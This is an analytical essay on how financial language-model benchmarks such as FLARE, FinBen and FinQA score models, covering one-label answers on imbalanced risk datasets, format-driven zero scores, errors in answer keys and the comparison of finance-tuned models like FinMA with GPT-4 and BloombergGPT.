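One of FinBen's fraud datasets, ccf, has 2,278 card transactions. Xie and colleagues report that FinGPT, a finance-tuned model based on LLaMA, scored an F1 of 1.00 and an MCC of 0.00 on it. FinGPT could have got these scores by labelling every transaction legitimate if the test set had at most seven frauds. With more, the F1 would round to 0.99. InternLM, a general model, has the same two scores. FinMA-7B scored 0.00 on both measures, as it would if it had called everything fraud or given no readable answers. FinGPT and FinMA-7B are at opposite ends of the F1 scale,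 but there is no sign that either could tell a fraud from an ordinary purchase.

FinGPT did the same on two insurance datasets, with F1 scores of 0.96 and 0.98 and an MCC of 0.00 on both. (The entries for ChatGPT and GPT-4 on most of the risk datasets repeat their German credit scores, so they are no use for comparison.)

The one-label answers seem more likely to result from the input than from poor instruction-following, the cause Xie and colleagues give. Poor instruction-following may explain some models' answers, but a model that answers "no" 2,278 times has followed the instruction to reply with only "yes" or "no". Each ccf transaction consists of an amount and 28 numbers, V1 to V28, produced by a statistical transformation. The prompt doesn't explain what a high V14 means, and, as with the credit records, the model has no past cases to learn from. Without that information, always giving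 the more common answer is sensible, and it is the best available strategy if the goal is accuracy. In their conference slides for FinBen, Xie and colleagues report that all the language models lag behind traditional methods in risk management.

The German and Australian credit data in FLARE are less lopsided, but the same pattern appears:

| Model | German F1 | German MCC | Australian F1 | Australian MCC |
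|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 0.52 | 0.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| FinMA-7B | 0.17 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| ChatGPT | 0.20 | -0.10 | 0.41 | 0.00 |
| GPT-4 | 0.55 | -0.02 | 0.74 | 0.47 |

On the German data, Vicuna's F1 is three times FinMA's. The scores match the formula for one-label answers, which gives 0.52 for a label that covers 66% of the customers and 0.17 for one that covers the other 34%. Vicuna therefore most likely called everyone a good risk, and FinMA called everyone a bad one. On the Australian data, FinMA's 0.41 and Vicuna's 0.26 fit the same formula with a split of 57% to 43%, but there FinMA happened to repeat the more common label.

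The F1 scores also don't account for the cost of each mistake. The *German Credit dataset* (Hofmann, 1994) includes a cost table in which calling a bad customer good costs 5 and calling a good customer bad costs 1. With 66 good and 34 bad customers, approving everyone costs 34 × 5 = 170, and rejecting everyone costs 66. By this measure, FinMA's answers were much better than Vicuna's, although a bank that rejected every applicant would earn nothing from lending.

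Only GPT-4's result on the Australian data shows real skill, but it is hard to see how a model could judge a borrower from that data without any examples. According to the prompt, the attribute values "have been changed to meaningless symbols" to protect confidentiality. The dataset has been public since 1987, so GPT-4's training data may have included it.

### Zeros that come from the format

Some of the lowest scores in FLARE and FinBen probably have little to do with finance. The clearest case is ECTSum, where the expected answers are strings of zeros and ones. On this task, every model in the FinBen paper has ROUGE scores of 0.00, and every model in both the FinBen and PIXIU papers has a BERTScore of 0.00. In the PIXIU paper, every model also has a BARTScore of exactly -5.18. Different summaries are unlikely to get identical scores, so the scoring program probably compared the same text,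 perhaps an empty one, for every model.

Xie and colleagues attribute the failure to the required format, which they say GPT-4 and ChatGPT struggle with, particularly when the input is long. FLAME uses the same dataset with a different instruction, to summarize the call in bullet points totaling at most 50 words. Its 23 models have BERTScores between 0.585 and 0.777. The models clearly produced summaries that a program could score, though these scores don't show that the summaries were good.

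FinMA's 0.00 on FiNER-ORD is a similar case. The format was difficult but possible to follow, since GPT-4 scored 0.77 and ChatGPT 0.28. FLAME also requires a label for every word, but it uses a different prompt and a separate extraction step, and the lowest score any model gets is 0.49. FLAME's models are mostly newer, and it uses macro F1 instead of entity F1, so the improvement can't all be due to the prompt and the extractor.

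In FinBen, Xie and colleagues describe FinGPT as fine-tuned for sentiment analysis, yet they report an F1 and an accuracy of 0.00 for it on FPB, a sentiment dataset. Random guessing among the three labels would get about a third of the 970 sentences right, so the scoring program must have found almost no permitted labels in FinGPT's replies. The zero is therefore not evidence against the claim by FinGPT's developers that they built a sentiment model.

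FinGPT's score on TSA, another sentiment dataset, supports this explanation. TSA uses root mean square error, the typical distance between the model's number and the answer key, so lower is better and 0.00 would mean perfect predictions. FinGPT's entry is 0.00, most plausibly because the program had no usable numbers and recorded a zero.

On Headlines, FinGPT and six other models in FinBen all scored 0.60. Seven models are unlikely to get the same score to two decimal places through skill. They may all have answered "No" to every question, or the program may have treated anything other than a clear "Yes" as "No". If so, a model with no skill would score 0.60 on this dataset, and a model with 0.66 is only slightly better.

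Unlike some other tasks with zero scores, FNXL seems to be hard however it is scored. The model has to match numbers in company filings to accounting tags, of which the full dataset has 2,794. All the models in FinBen scored 0.00. Matlin and colleagues gave partial credit for each number a model put under the right tag, but their best model, DeepSeek-R1, still reached only 0.057.

### Is following the format part of the skill?

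One could argue that FinMA's zero on FiNER-ORD is fair because a format failure is a real failure. The instruction states the format, and some models follow it. A bank that sorts thousands of news items a day needs labels that its software can read, so it has no use for a model that writes a thoughtful paragraph instead.

I find this convincing for some formats, such as replying with one of three words, because a model that can't do that reliably will cause trouble in most software. It is much less convincing for ECTSum, because hardly anyone who wants a summary of an earnings call wants a string of zeros and ones. A firm could also fix many format problems with little effort by rewording the prompt or adding an extraction step, but it can't easily fix a model that misunderstands central bank statements.

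A single score also mixes the ability to give a readable answer with the ability to give a correct one. Suppose one model gives a readable answer to 60% of the questions and is right on 95% of those, while another always gives a readable answer and is right 57% of the time. Both score 0.57. A better prompt would probably help the first model, but the second needs a better grasp of the subject. Evaluators could separate these cases by reporting the share of readable answers next to the usual score. Accuracy on the readable answers alone would overrate a model that replied only to the easy questions.

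### From many scores to one rank

A leaderboard has to combine these metrics into one ranking, but they use different scales. F1 and exact match run from 0 to 1, MCC can be negative, BARTScore is always negative in these results, and a lower root mean square error is better. FinGPT's error of 0.00 on TSA would therefore count as a terrible result in a plain average, but as a perfect one if the scale for error were reversed.

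The choice of metric also matters more when many datasets share the same weakness. Nine of the 36 datasets in the FinBen preprint concern credit, fraud, bankruptcy or insurance claims, and Xie and colleagues report both F1 and MCC for them. If a leaderboard used F1 and weighted every dataset equally, a quarter of the weight would go to datasets on which a model can often score above 0.9 by giving the same one-word answer every time.

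Matlin and colleagues let users of FLAME choose how much each score counts, depending on the task's difficulty and its relevance to their field. The researchers also adjust for how widely the models' scores vary on each task. This can prevent tasks with a wide range of scores from dominating the total, but it can also magnify tiny differences. If the worst model on each dataset got 0 and the best got 1, the gap of 0.014 between them on EDTSum would count as much as the gap of 0.445 on FPB.

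Even with sensible metrics, the order can depend on how one groups the datasets. Here are two invented models:

| Dataset and metric | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| FPB (F1) | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| FiQA-SA (F1) | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| Headlines (F1) | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| FinQA (exact match) | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Fraud detection (MCC) | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| **Average of the five datasets** | **0.64** | **0.62** |
| **Average of the three task types** | **0.47** | **0.51** |

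Model A is ahead if all five datasets count equally, because three of them involve labelling short texts, which it does well. Model B is ahead if those three are averaged into one text classification score that counts equally with question answering and fraud detection. A firm that wants to sort news should choose A, and one that needs calculations from company reports should choose B, regardless of their overall ranking.

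## How reliable the answer keys are

A score measures how closely a model's answers match an answer key written by people. For the Financial PhraseBank (FPB), a small panel voted on the label for each sentence. For FinQA, a finance professional wrote each question and its answer. Both methods leave some wrong or debatable answers in the key, so a model can lose marks for a correct answer.

### A panel vote on each sentence

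Malo, Takala and colleagues built FPB from English news about companies listed on the Helsinki stock exchange (*Good Debt or Bad Debt*, 2013). Their 16 annotators were three researchers and 13 master's students from Aalto University's business school. Five to eight of them labelled each sentence, and the majority label became the answer key.

The annotators had to judge, from an investor's point of view, whether the news might have a positive, negative or neutral influence on the share price. They were supposed to use only the information in the sentence, without speculating or drawing on what they knew about the company. They had some worked examples but no fixed rules about particular words.

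As a check, all 16 annotators labelled the same 150 sentences. Any two of them agreed 74.9% of the time on average. Agreement was 98.7% on positive versus negative and 94.2% on negative versus neutral, but only 75.2% on positive versus neutral. Malo and colleagues explain that real good news is hard to tell from "company glitter", the upbeat language of press releases. One of their examples is a sentence about a partnership that gives a shipping company the chance to renew its fleet and become more efficient, which could be good news or just what companies always say about partnerships.

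FLARE uses all the sentences, including those the annotators disagreed on. The annotators were unanimous on 47% of the sentences. On another 13%, at most 65% of the annotators chose the label in the key. In a panel of five, that means a vote of three to two, so one annotator's absence could have changed the label.

Removing annotators who disagree with the others raises agreement, but it doesn't necessarily make the answer key more accurate. For *Tracking Turbulence Through Financial News During COVID-19* (2021), the researchers dropped an annotator who agreed poorly with two other experts. That annotator probably disagreed because they were more willing to call an article positive or negative. The remaining labels are more consistent, but nobody showed that the dropped ones were wrong.

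### Why GPT-4 does better on unanimous sentences

Li, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, tested GPT-4 on two versions of FPB. Its zero-shot score was 0.83 on sentences where at least half the annotators agreed and 0.96 on sentences where all of them did. The first version includes the unanimous sentences, so the gap between unanimous and contested sentences is larger than the two scores suggest. If GPT-4 got 96% of the unanimous sentences right, it must have got only about 72% of the contested ones right to score 83% overall.

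Models may score lower on sentences with contested labels because those labels are so arbitrary that no reader could predict them reliably, which would limit every model's score. Alternatively, the sentences that annotators labeled unanimously may be easier to understand.

The annotators' own agreement with the key supports the idea of a ceiling. They all matched it on the unanimous sentences, and the share who matched it on the others is roughly known, so the average annotator must have matched the key on between 82% and 88% of all sentences. This range slightly overstates their agreement, because their own votes helped decide the key. GPT-4's 83% is in that range, so it matched the key about as often as the average annotator did.

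Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, give results for each level of agreement. They tested newer OpenAI models zero-shot, along with two small models that had been fine-tuned for financial sentiment. FinBERT-Tone learned from analyst reports, and FinBERT-Prosus learned from 3,101 of the FPB sentences themselves. The scores are macro F1:

| Annotators who chose the key's label | Sentences | GPT-4o | FinBERT-Tone | FinBERT-Prosus |
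|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2,262 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| 75–99% | 1,191 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| 66–74% | 765 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 50–65% | 627 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.72 |

In the two most contested groups, GPT-4o's score is close to the share of annotators who chose the key's label, though the comparison is rough because macro F1 is not the same as accuracy. A reader who had never seen the panel's labels could hardly be expected to do much better. Even FinBERT-Prosus, which had trained on most of these sentences with their labels, scored only 0.72 in the most contested group. In the other two groups, GPT-4o is clearly below the annotators, so disagreement among them can't explain all of its errors.

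Ease of reading also matters, but apparently less than agreement. Vamvourellis and Mehta divided the sentences into four groups using a standard readability formula based on word and sentence length. GPT-4o scored 0.85 on the simplest quarter and 0.73 on the most complex, a much smaller gap than between the unanimous and the most contested sentences. They did not publish scores by readability and agreement together, so GPT-4o could still have scored higher on unanimous sentences partly because they were simpler.

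An older result suggests that the unanimous sentences aren't easy in the simple sense of containing obviously good or bad words. Malo and colleagues tested a program that only counted positive and negative words from a general dictionary. From their figures, it labelled about 54% of the unanimous sentences correctly and 51% of the full set. Their own model, which took account of phrases such as "profit fell", got about 82% of the unanimous sentences right and 73% of the full set.

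The direction of the errors suggests that models also draw the line between neutral and positive in a different place from the answer key, which is a third explanation. Just over half of GPT-4o's errors were neutral sentences that it labeled positive. It made the opposite mistake less than half as often, and it almost never confused positive with negative. If the contested labels were only random noise, the errors should have been more balanced. OpenAI's o3-mini, a model trained to reason before it answers, favored positive much more strongly, giving that label to 53% of all sentences, compared with 28% in the key.

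Examples can teach a model where the panel draws the line between labels, but they close only a small part of the gap between the full set and the unanimous sentences. In the tests by Li and colleagues, five worked examples raised GPT-4's accuracy on the full set from 0.83 to 0.86. FinBERT, trained on thousands of the panel's labels, also reached 0.86 on the full set, but 0.97 on the unanimous sentences. Most of the gap therefore remains even after training on the panel's labels, and a ceiling set by those labels explains this better than a weakness in GPT-4 does. A general model that scores 0.83 on FPB would probably gain little from understanding the sentences better.

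### How experts wrote FinQA

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2021) hired eleven finance professionals in the United States through a freelancing website to write the questions in *FinQA*. The professionals worked from pages of company earnings reports and could write up to two questions per page, at about $2 a question. For every question, they wrote out the calculation in at most five steps and marked the sentences and table rows it relied on. The annotation software checked that the steps were valid, but it could not check whether they answered the question.

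To test the quality of the data, Chen and colleagues hired two more professionals to answer 200 of the questions. Their answers matched the key 92.25% and 90.06% of the time, an average of about 91%. Workers from a general crowdsourcing site averaged 50.68%, so the questions clearly require some knowledge of finance, or at least of financial reports. For ConvFinQA, the conversational version, Li and colleagues report similar scores of 89% for experts and 47% for crowd workers.

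The 91% is often used as the human level that models should reach, but the missing 9% includes mistakes in the key as well as mistakes by the two professionals. The professionals agreed with each other on 92.65% of the questions, but both can have matched the key on at most 90.06%, the lower of their two scores. If agreement means giving the same answer, they agreed on an answer different from the key's on at least 2.6% of the questions, or about five of the 200. When two professionals independently arrive at the same number, the key is more likely to be wrong than they are, although they can both make the same mistake.

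### What audits have found

*FinanceReasoning* (Tang, E et al., 2025) contains the most thorough audit. Graduate students in finance and computer science checked four public datasets, and two Chartered Financial Analysts settled disagreements. Two of the datasets, CodeFinQA and CodeTAT-QA, are versions of FinQA and TAT-QA in which the solution is a short computer program.

| | CodeFinQA | CodeTAT-QA |
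|---|---|---|
| Questions checked | 795 | 288 |
| Answers corrected | 55 (6.9%) | 19 (6.6%) |
| Questions reworded because they were ambiguous | 58 (7.3%) | 9 (3.1%) |
| DeepSeek-V3, before and after | 61.8% → 85.4% | 89.2% → 91.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1, before and after | 60.9% → 87.4% | 89.6% → 93.8% |

One of the ambiguous phrases was "the range of". A model could reasonably answer with two numbers, such as 70.18 to 81.05, or with the difference between them, 10.87.

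A better answer key can't explain all of the rise in CodeFinQA scores. Tang and colleagues changed 14% of the questions or answers, so a model that got all of those wrong before and right afterwards would gain only 14 points. The two models gained 24 and 27. The rest probably came from new instructions to the models about the units, percentages, signs and decimal places in their answers. The researchers also reduced the permitted numerical error from 1% to 0.2%, which on its own should have lowered the scores.

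The two models also switched order. DeepSeek-V3 led by seven questions on the original CodeFinQA, and DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model, led by 16 on the revised version. The answer key and the scoring changed together, so the audit doesn't show which change reversed the order, but it does show that a one-point lead on the original dataset meant very little.

If the error rate in FLARE's copy of FinQA is similar, about 7%, a model that answered every question correctly would score about 93%. A model that matched the two professionals' 91% could then improve its score by only about two points.

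*Program of Thoughts for Financial Reasoning* (2025) reviewed 100 FinQA questions that a model had got wrong and found that 7% had a wrong, incomplete or ambiguous question or key. Because this is a share of the model's errors, it would come to only about 2% of all questions for a model that fails 30% of the test. When the model gave a signed difference and the key had the absolute value, the reviewers counted it as the model's error. Other auditors might have called the question ambiguous, so audits disagree partly because they define errors differently.

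Aiera, a company that uses language models to analyse financial transcripts and documents, checked the copy of FinQA that the PIXIU project distributes. It found several wrong calculations and a recurring confusion between "portion", "ratio" and "proportion". If 30 of 100 balls are green, the portion is 30 and the proportion is 0.3, but the answer key often has the decimal whichever of the three words the question uses. Aiera did not publish an error rate, but it released 91 hand-verified questions as Aiera's *FinQA*.

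A clean set of 91 questions is too small to measure accuracy precisely. By the usual formula, it gives a margin of about nine points either way for a model that gets 70% right. Aiera calculates that 91 questions are enough for a margin of two points, but that would take about 2,000. For comparing two strong models, 1,147 questions with some wrong answers may be more useful than 91 without any. Hand-checked material can also contain slips, as when Aiera's article gives the percentage as 3% in explaining the balls.

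ConvFinQA seems to have no published audit. It extends FinQA, so it has probably inherited some of FinQA's errors. They could matter more in ConvFinQA, because a wrong answer in the key for one question also appears in the prompt for the next.

Error rates in the answer keys of newer benchmarks vary a lot. For *Recognition Is Not Grounding* (2026), a multilingual test of finding evidence in financial reports, two experts reviewed a tenth of the items. They corrected 1.3% of the numbers in one task and 2.1% of the facts in another, and the corrections changed scores by at most 1.4 points. The blogger theagenticanalyst reports in *finance ai benchmarks are misleading* that the answer key is wrong for 2.2% of the questions in FinRetrieval, and that 12% of the public questions in BigFinanceBench have problems. These figures deserve less weight because they come from one person's checks.

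Some researchers now use models to look for errors in the answer key. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) ran several models on all the questions and reviewed every answer marked wrong. It then revised 67 incomplete answers in the key and 15 that the source text did not support. The method is efficient, but it can't find an error in the key if every model made the same error. It may also favour the models that were run, because only their answers were used to check the key.

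### Three loan agreements

FLARE's NER dataset draws on a narrower set of sources than any of the others. According to Li and colleagues, it comes from eight financial agreements totaling about 55,000 words, five for training and three for testing. The 98 test sentences come from just those three agreements. If one of them uses an unusual name for the borrower on every page, an annotator's decision about how to label that name affects many answers.

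The three entity types are also too coarse to distinguish a lender from a borrower or a regulator, which someone assessing credit risk would presumably want to do. Li and colleagues left out the fourth type, miscellaneous, because they considered it ambiguous. Matlin and colleagues excluded datasets of this kind from FLAME or gave them experimental status, on the grounds that their oversimplified entity types could distort the real distribution of names.

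### What a 5% error rate does

Suppose that a test has 1,000 questions and the key is wrong on 50 of them. A perfect model disagrees with the key on all 50 and scores 95%. More generally, if *e* is the share of wrong answers in the key,

score = (1 − *e*) × accuracy where the key is right + *e* × share of the key's errors that the model repeats

The last term can put a weaker model ahead. In this invented example, both models do equally well where the key is right, but Model B repeats 20 of the key's 50 errors:

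| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers where the key is right (950 questions) | 920 | 920 |
| Right answers where the key is wrong (50 questions) | 50 | 30 |
| **True accuracy** | **97%** | **95%** |
| Key's errors repeated | 0 | 20 |
| **Published score** | **92%** | **94%** |

Suppose 5% of a key's answers are wrong, and model A appears two points worse than model B when it is actually two points better. If neither model repeated any of the key's errors, and the errors fell at random, both would lose about 5% of their score and A would normally stay ahead. Random errors can still reverse a very small lead if they happen to fall on questions that A answered correctly and B did not. Larger reversals require one model to repeat the key's errors, most obviously because it was trained on labels from the same people.

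### Learning the annotators' habits

FinMA-7B's score of 0.94 on FPB is hard to explain by reading comprehension alone. If the test portion has the same mix of sentences as the whole dataset, FinMA must have matched the key on about 89% of the sentences the annotators disagreed on, even if it made no mistakes on the unanimous ones. The annotators matched the key on only about two-thirds to three-quarters of those contested sentences. FinMA was apparently better at predicting the annotators' vote than the average annotator was. It could have learned their labelling habits from the training sentences, or recognised near-copies of those sentences in the test.

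These habits can conflict with good financial judgement. Vamvourellis and Mehta found that the annotators generally labelled even a 1% rise in sales as positive. Models that reasoned at length sometimes called such a rise neutral or negative because it was too small to matter, especially if it came from an acquisition. The researchers describe this as economically sound, but the answer is marked wrong. A fine-tuned model that has learned to call every rise positive is marked right even when the rise is too small to matter.

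Some disagreements with the answer key are model errors. In another case, o3-mini labelled a neutral sentence positive because it treated a company's presence in a few American towns as evidence of growth. Fine-tuned models also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the annotators. *FinBERT* (2019) reports that its model could fail to identify the higher of two figures if the sentence had no word such as "increased".

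The effect of training on matching labels is even clearer for the loan agreements. Li and colleagues include results for a conditional random field, a statistical method for labelling words that is much older and simpler than a language model. After training on the other five agreements, it had an entity F1 of 83 out of 100, while GPT-4 scored 57 with twenty worked examples and 36 with none. When trained on general news instead, the same method scored 17. The five agreements contained examples of how these annotators labelled the standard phrases of a loan agreement, such as whether "bank" counts as a name, and the method's lead over GPT-4 can hardly come from a better understanding of lending.

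Fine-tuning can teach a model the labeling habits of the panel that wrote the answer key, and some of what it learns is useful. A firm that wants to process thousands of similar agreements in the same way needs a model that follows its conventions, and fine-tuning is a good way to get one. To test a claim about financial understanding, researchers could have a second panel label the same test sentences without seeing the first panel's answers. A model that had mainly learned the first panel's habits would lose much of its lead on the new key, while one that understood the sentences should score about the same on both.

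## GPT-4 and finance-tuned models compared on FLARE

In the NeurIPS version of the PIXIU paper, FinMA-7B beat GPT-4 on three of FLARE's fifteen datasets, and it had trained on labelled examples from all three. GPT-4 was ahead on eleven, and both models scored zero on ECTSum. These 2023 results no longer help in choosing a model, since GPT-4 and LLaMA have had several generations of successors. But Xie and colleagues based their case for finance-specific models on the results, and later papers still cite them.

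### Training FinMA

Xie and colleagues made the four FinMA models by fine-tuning LLaMA models with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters. The number of epochs (full passes through the training examples) varied among the four.

| Model | Starting model | Training data | Epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinMA-7B | LLaMA 7B | Language tasks | 15 |
| FinMA-30B | LLaMA 30B | Language tasks | 20 |
| FinMA-7B-trade | LLaMA 7B | Share price tasks | 15 |
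| FinMA-7B-full | LLaMA 7B | Everything in FIT | 3 |

Training FinMA-7B took 8 A100 GPUs, and training FinMA-30B took 128. Xie and colleagues lacked the computing power to train the larger model on all of FIT. FinMA-7B-full was trained on more varied data than FinMA-7B but for only a fifth as many passes, so a difference between their scores could come from either the data or the number of passes.

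FIT pairs each FPB training sentence with ten different instructions, so over 15 epochs FinMA-7B could have been trained on the same sentence and label 150 times. The number may be lower, because the developers kept the saved version that did best on the validation data.

### The 2023 scores

"Seen" and "unseen" in this table refer to FinMA-7B and FinMA-30B, which did not train on share prices.

| Dataset and metric | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | BloombergGPT | FinMA-7B | FinMA-30B |
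|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Seen** | | | | | |
| FPB (F1) | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.94 | 0.88 |
| FiQA-SA (F1) | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Headlines (average F1) | 0.77 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| NER (entity F1) | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| FinQA (exact match) | 0.58 | 0.63 | – | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| ConvFinQA (exact match) | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.43 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| **Unseen** | | | | | |
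| FOMC (F1) | 0.64 | 0.71 | – | 0.49 | 0.43 |
| FiNER-ORD (entity F1) | 0.28 | 0.77 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| EDTSum (BERTScore) | 0.66 | 0.67 | – | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ECTSum (BERTScore) | 0.00 | 0.00 | – | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| German credit (F1) | 0.20 | 0.55 | – | 0.17 | 0.53 |
| Australian credit (F1) | 0.41 | 0.74 | – | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| BigData22 (accuracy) | 0.53 | 0.54 | – | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| ACL18 (accuracy) | 0.50 | 0.52 | – | 0.49 | 0.49 |
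| CIKM18 (accuracy) | 0.55 | 0.57 | – | 0.43 | 0.43 |

In Xie and colleagues' table, GPT-4 leads on eleven of the fifteen datasets by these metrics, even when compared with the best of the four FinMA models on each one. The table therefore does not support their claim that FinMA significantly outperforms GPT-4 and the other models on most FLARE tasks, including share price prediction.

In predicting share price movements on ACL18, FinMA-7B-full has an accuracy of 0.51 against GPT-4's 0.52. Its MCC is slightly higher, at 0.03 against 0.02, but a gap that small on 3,720 items could easily be due to chance. On CIKM18, GPT-4 is right 57% of the time. Cao, Gang and Veluri (2026) found in *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* that always giving the more common answer would be right 58% of the time on FLARE's version of that test set.

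FinMA-7B's five-point lead on FiQA-SA is also weak evidence, because with 235 test items the margin of error on the difference is about seven points. Its leads on FPB and Headlines are too large to be due to chance.

### Unequal conditions

The models in the table were trained, prompted and scored differently. FinMA-7B had trained on thousands of labelled sentences for FPB, while GPT-4 had no worked examples in its prompt and BloombergGPT had five. On Headlines, GPT-4 and BloombergGPT both had five examples. On NER, GPT-4 had five and BloombergGPT had twenty. Human readers scored some of the general models' replies, whereas a program scored all of FinMA's.

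Worked examples in the prompt gave the general models an advantage, but usually a small one. In the final version of their 2023 paper, Li and colleagues report that five examples raised GPT-4's score by three points on FPB, one on FiQA-SA and two on Headlines. Twenty examples raised it by 21 points on NER, where the model must infer which names the annotators wanted. For sentiment and headlines, mixing zero-shot and few-shot scores therefore affects the comparison much less than FinMA's training on the same datasets.

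Xie and colleagues took GPT-4's scores on the six seen datasets from an earlier version of the paper by Li and colleagues, and the final version has different figures. In the final version, GPT-4 scores 0.87 zero-shot on FiQA-SA, which would put it ahead of FinMA-7B, and 0.57 on NER, which would put it slightly behind.

*Exploring Large Language Models for Financial Applications* (2025), a review of FinMA, argues that FLARE allows a comparison with BloombergGPT "under comparable settings" because its test sets match Bloomberg's unreleased ones in size and distribution. Matching the share of neutral sentences removes one source of error, but the sentences still differ, as do the prompts and the models' training on the task.

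Cao and colleagues consider two explanations for FinMA's lead on Headlines. FLARE's scoring program counts any reply other than an exact "Yes" as "No", so FinMA may have gained from learning to answer in that form, or it may just be better at the task. They did not run FinMA and could not tell which explanation was right.

The format explanation seems weak for the gap with GPT-4, because GPT-4's 0.86 comes from an outside paper, not FLARE's own runs. Training on the headline labels may be a simpler explanation. Li and colleagues report that BERT, an older and much smaller general model, scored 0.95 on their version of the dataset after fine-tuning on those labels. BERT had no other special training in finance, and as a classifier it can only choose between the permitted labels, so it can't get the format wrong. Training on the labels is apparently enough to get close to FinMA's 0.97.

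### Why FinMA did worse on unseen datasets

Xie and colleagues attribute the poor results on unseen datasets to the lack of diverse tasks in FIT and the difficult answer formats. For credit scoring, they also blame the tabular input and the uneven mix of good and bad customers.

They also suspect that training on classification made FinMA worse at writing. On EDTSum, a news summarization task, Vicuna-7B has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.22 and FinMA-7B has 0.09, although both started from LLaMA 7B. This explanation is plausible because Vicuna's fine-tuning data consisted of conversations, which contain a lot of continuous prose, while FinMA-7B had learned to produce labels, names and numbers.

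Whether more diverse training tasks help is harder to assess. FinMA-7B-full was trained on more varied tasks than FinMA-7B, yet the two have the same F1 on FOMC, FiNER-ORD and both credit datasets. On EDTSum, FinMA-7B-full has a higher ROUGE-1 score but a lower BERTScore. This comparison is a poor test, because the extra data also consisted of classification tasks and FinMA-7B-full trained for only three epochs. Still, the published results contain no evidence that adding financial tasks improved performance on unfamiliar ones.

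FinMA-7B scored a weighted F1 of 0.49 on FOMC, the fairest of the unseen tests. That is 22 points below GPT-4 but clearly better than labelling every sentence neutral, which would score about 0.31 because nearly half of the sentences in the full dataset are neutral.

### BloombergGPT against GPT-4

Wu and colleagues took about 53 days to train BloombergGPT from scratch. The training data included 363 billion tokens from financial documents dated 2007 to 2022. Most of these tokens came from web pages, which made up 42% of all the training data, while company filings made up 2%.

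Li and colleagues compared BloombergGPT's published scores with their own GPT-4 results and with the scores of small models fine-tuned for each dataset. The table gives their final results as F1 or accuracy out of 100, with the number of worked examples in brackets.

| Dataset | GPT-4, zero-shot | GPT-4, few-shot | BloombergGPT | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPB | 83 | 86 (5) | 51 (5) | 84 |
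| FiQA-SA | 87 | 88 (5) | 75 (5) | 87 |
| TweetFinSent | 69 | 72 (5) | – | 72 |
| Headlines | 84 | 86 (5) | 82 (5) | 95 |
| NER | 36 | 57 (20) | 61 (20) | 83 |
| REFinD | 42 | 47 (10) | – | 56 |
| FinQA | 69 | 70 (3) | – | 69 |
| ConvFinQA | 76 | – | 43 (0) | 61 |

TweetFinSent consists of tweets about stocks. REFinD tests whether a model can identify which of 22 types of relation links two entities in a company filing.

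GPT-4 beats BloombergGPT on Headlines, ConvFinQA and both sentiment datasets. The gap on FPB stands out because labelling every sentence neutral would score about 44, only seven points less than BloombergGPT. Badly formatted answers can't explain BloombergGPT's low score, because for tasks with fixed labels Wu and colleagues chose among the permitted labels by comparing the probabilities the model assigned to them, so every answer was valid.

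GPT-4's 33-point lead over BloombergGPT on ConvFinQA is stronger than it looks, because Li and colleagues gave GPT-4 its own answers to earlier questions in each conversation, mistakes included, while Wu and colleagues gave BloombergGPT the correct ones. GPT-4's four-point lead on Headlines is less certain, because Li and colleagues used a version of the dataset with six tags and Wu and colleagues used one with nine.

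BloombergGPT's lead on NER is also weak evidence for the value of financial training, because GPT-NeoX, a general model with 20 billion parameters, scored 61 as well. Wu and colleagues use an invented headline, in which "Mr. Musk adds new features to Twitter", to show why such tasks are hard without detailed guidelines. Annotators might mark "Mr. Musk" or only "Musk", and Twitter could be an organisation or a product. A model can learn these choices from examples, but it can't work them out from knowledge of finance.

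Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-4's larger size may explain its general advantage. Instruction tuning is another likely cause, since GPT-4 had it and BloombergGPT did not. BloombergGPT's prompts also contained no description of the task, only a short question such as "what is the sentiment?" after each sentence. The comparison shows that GPT-4 was the more useful model for most of these tasks in 2023, but it can't show whether training on Bloomberg's documents would have improved GPT-4 further.

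### What a bank with labelled data would compare

The unequal conditions matter less to someone who has labelled data. Suppose a bank has 5,000 news items labelled by its analysts and wants to label the next million in the same way. FinMA's 0.94 on FPB is relevant to this bank because FinMA was trained on FPB's labels, as the bank would train a model on its own. The bank has little reason to care whether the model can also assess credit records. It can run a model of FinMA's size on its own computers, which keeps confidential documents in the bank.

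This is a good defence of fine-tuning, but a weaker one of FinMA. The bank could also use its labels to train a much smaller model, and on most of the seen datasets that would have worked about as well or better:

| Dataset | FinMA-7B | Small fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| FPB | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| FiQA-SA | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Headlines | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| NER | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| FinQA | 0.06 | 0.69 |
| ConvFinQA | 0.25 | 0.61 |

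The test items are not identical, so gaps of two or three points mean little. FinMA has a clear advantage only on FPB. On the two calculation datasets, it scores far below FinQANet, a small model built for that kind of question. Both FinMA and GPT-4 offer the convenience of one model for all six tasks, but GPT-4 needs no further training.

The defence also assumes that the bank's future documents will resemble the labelled ones. The small model that did so well on loan agreements did very badly on them when trained on general news. A bank that moved from loan agreements to insurance contracts, for example, might need to label some of the new documents.

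Schlee, Lukassen and Weisser (2026), in *LabelFusion-TS*, tested how much labelled data helps on the central bank statements. They trained on sentences up to September 2015 and tested on 418 later ones. This is close to the bank's situation, since it also has to label documents written after its training data. Gemma 4 31B, a general model from Google, scored a weighted F1 of 64.1 out of 100 zero-shot, while RoBERTa-large, a much smaller model, scored 66.1 after fine-tuning.

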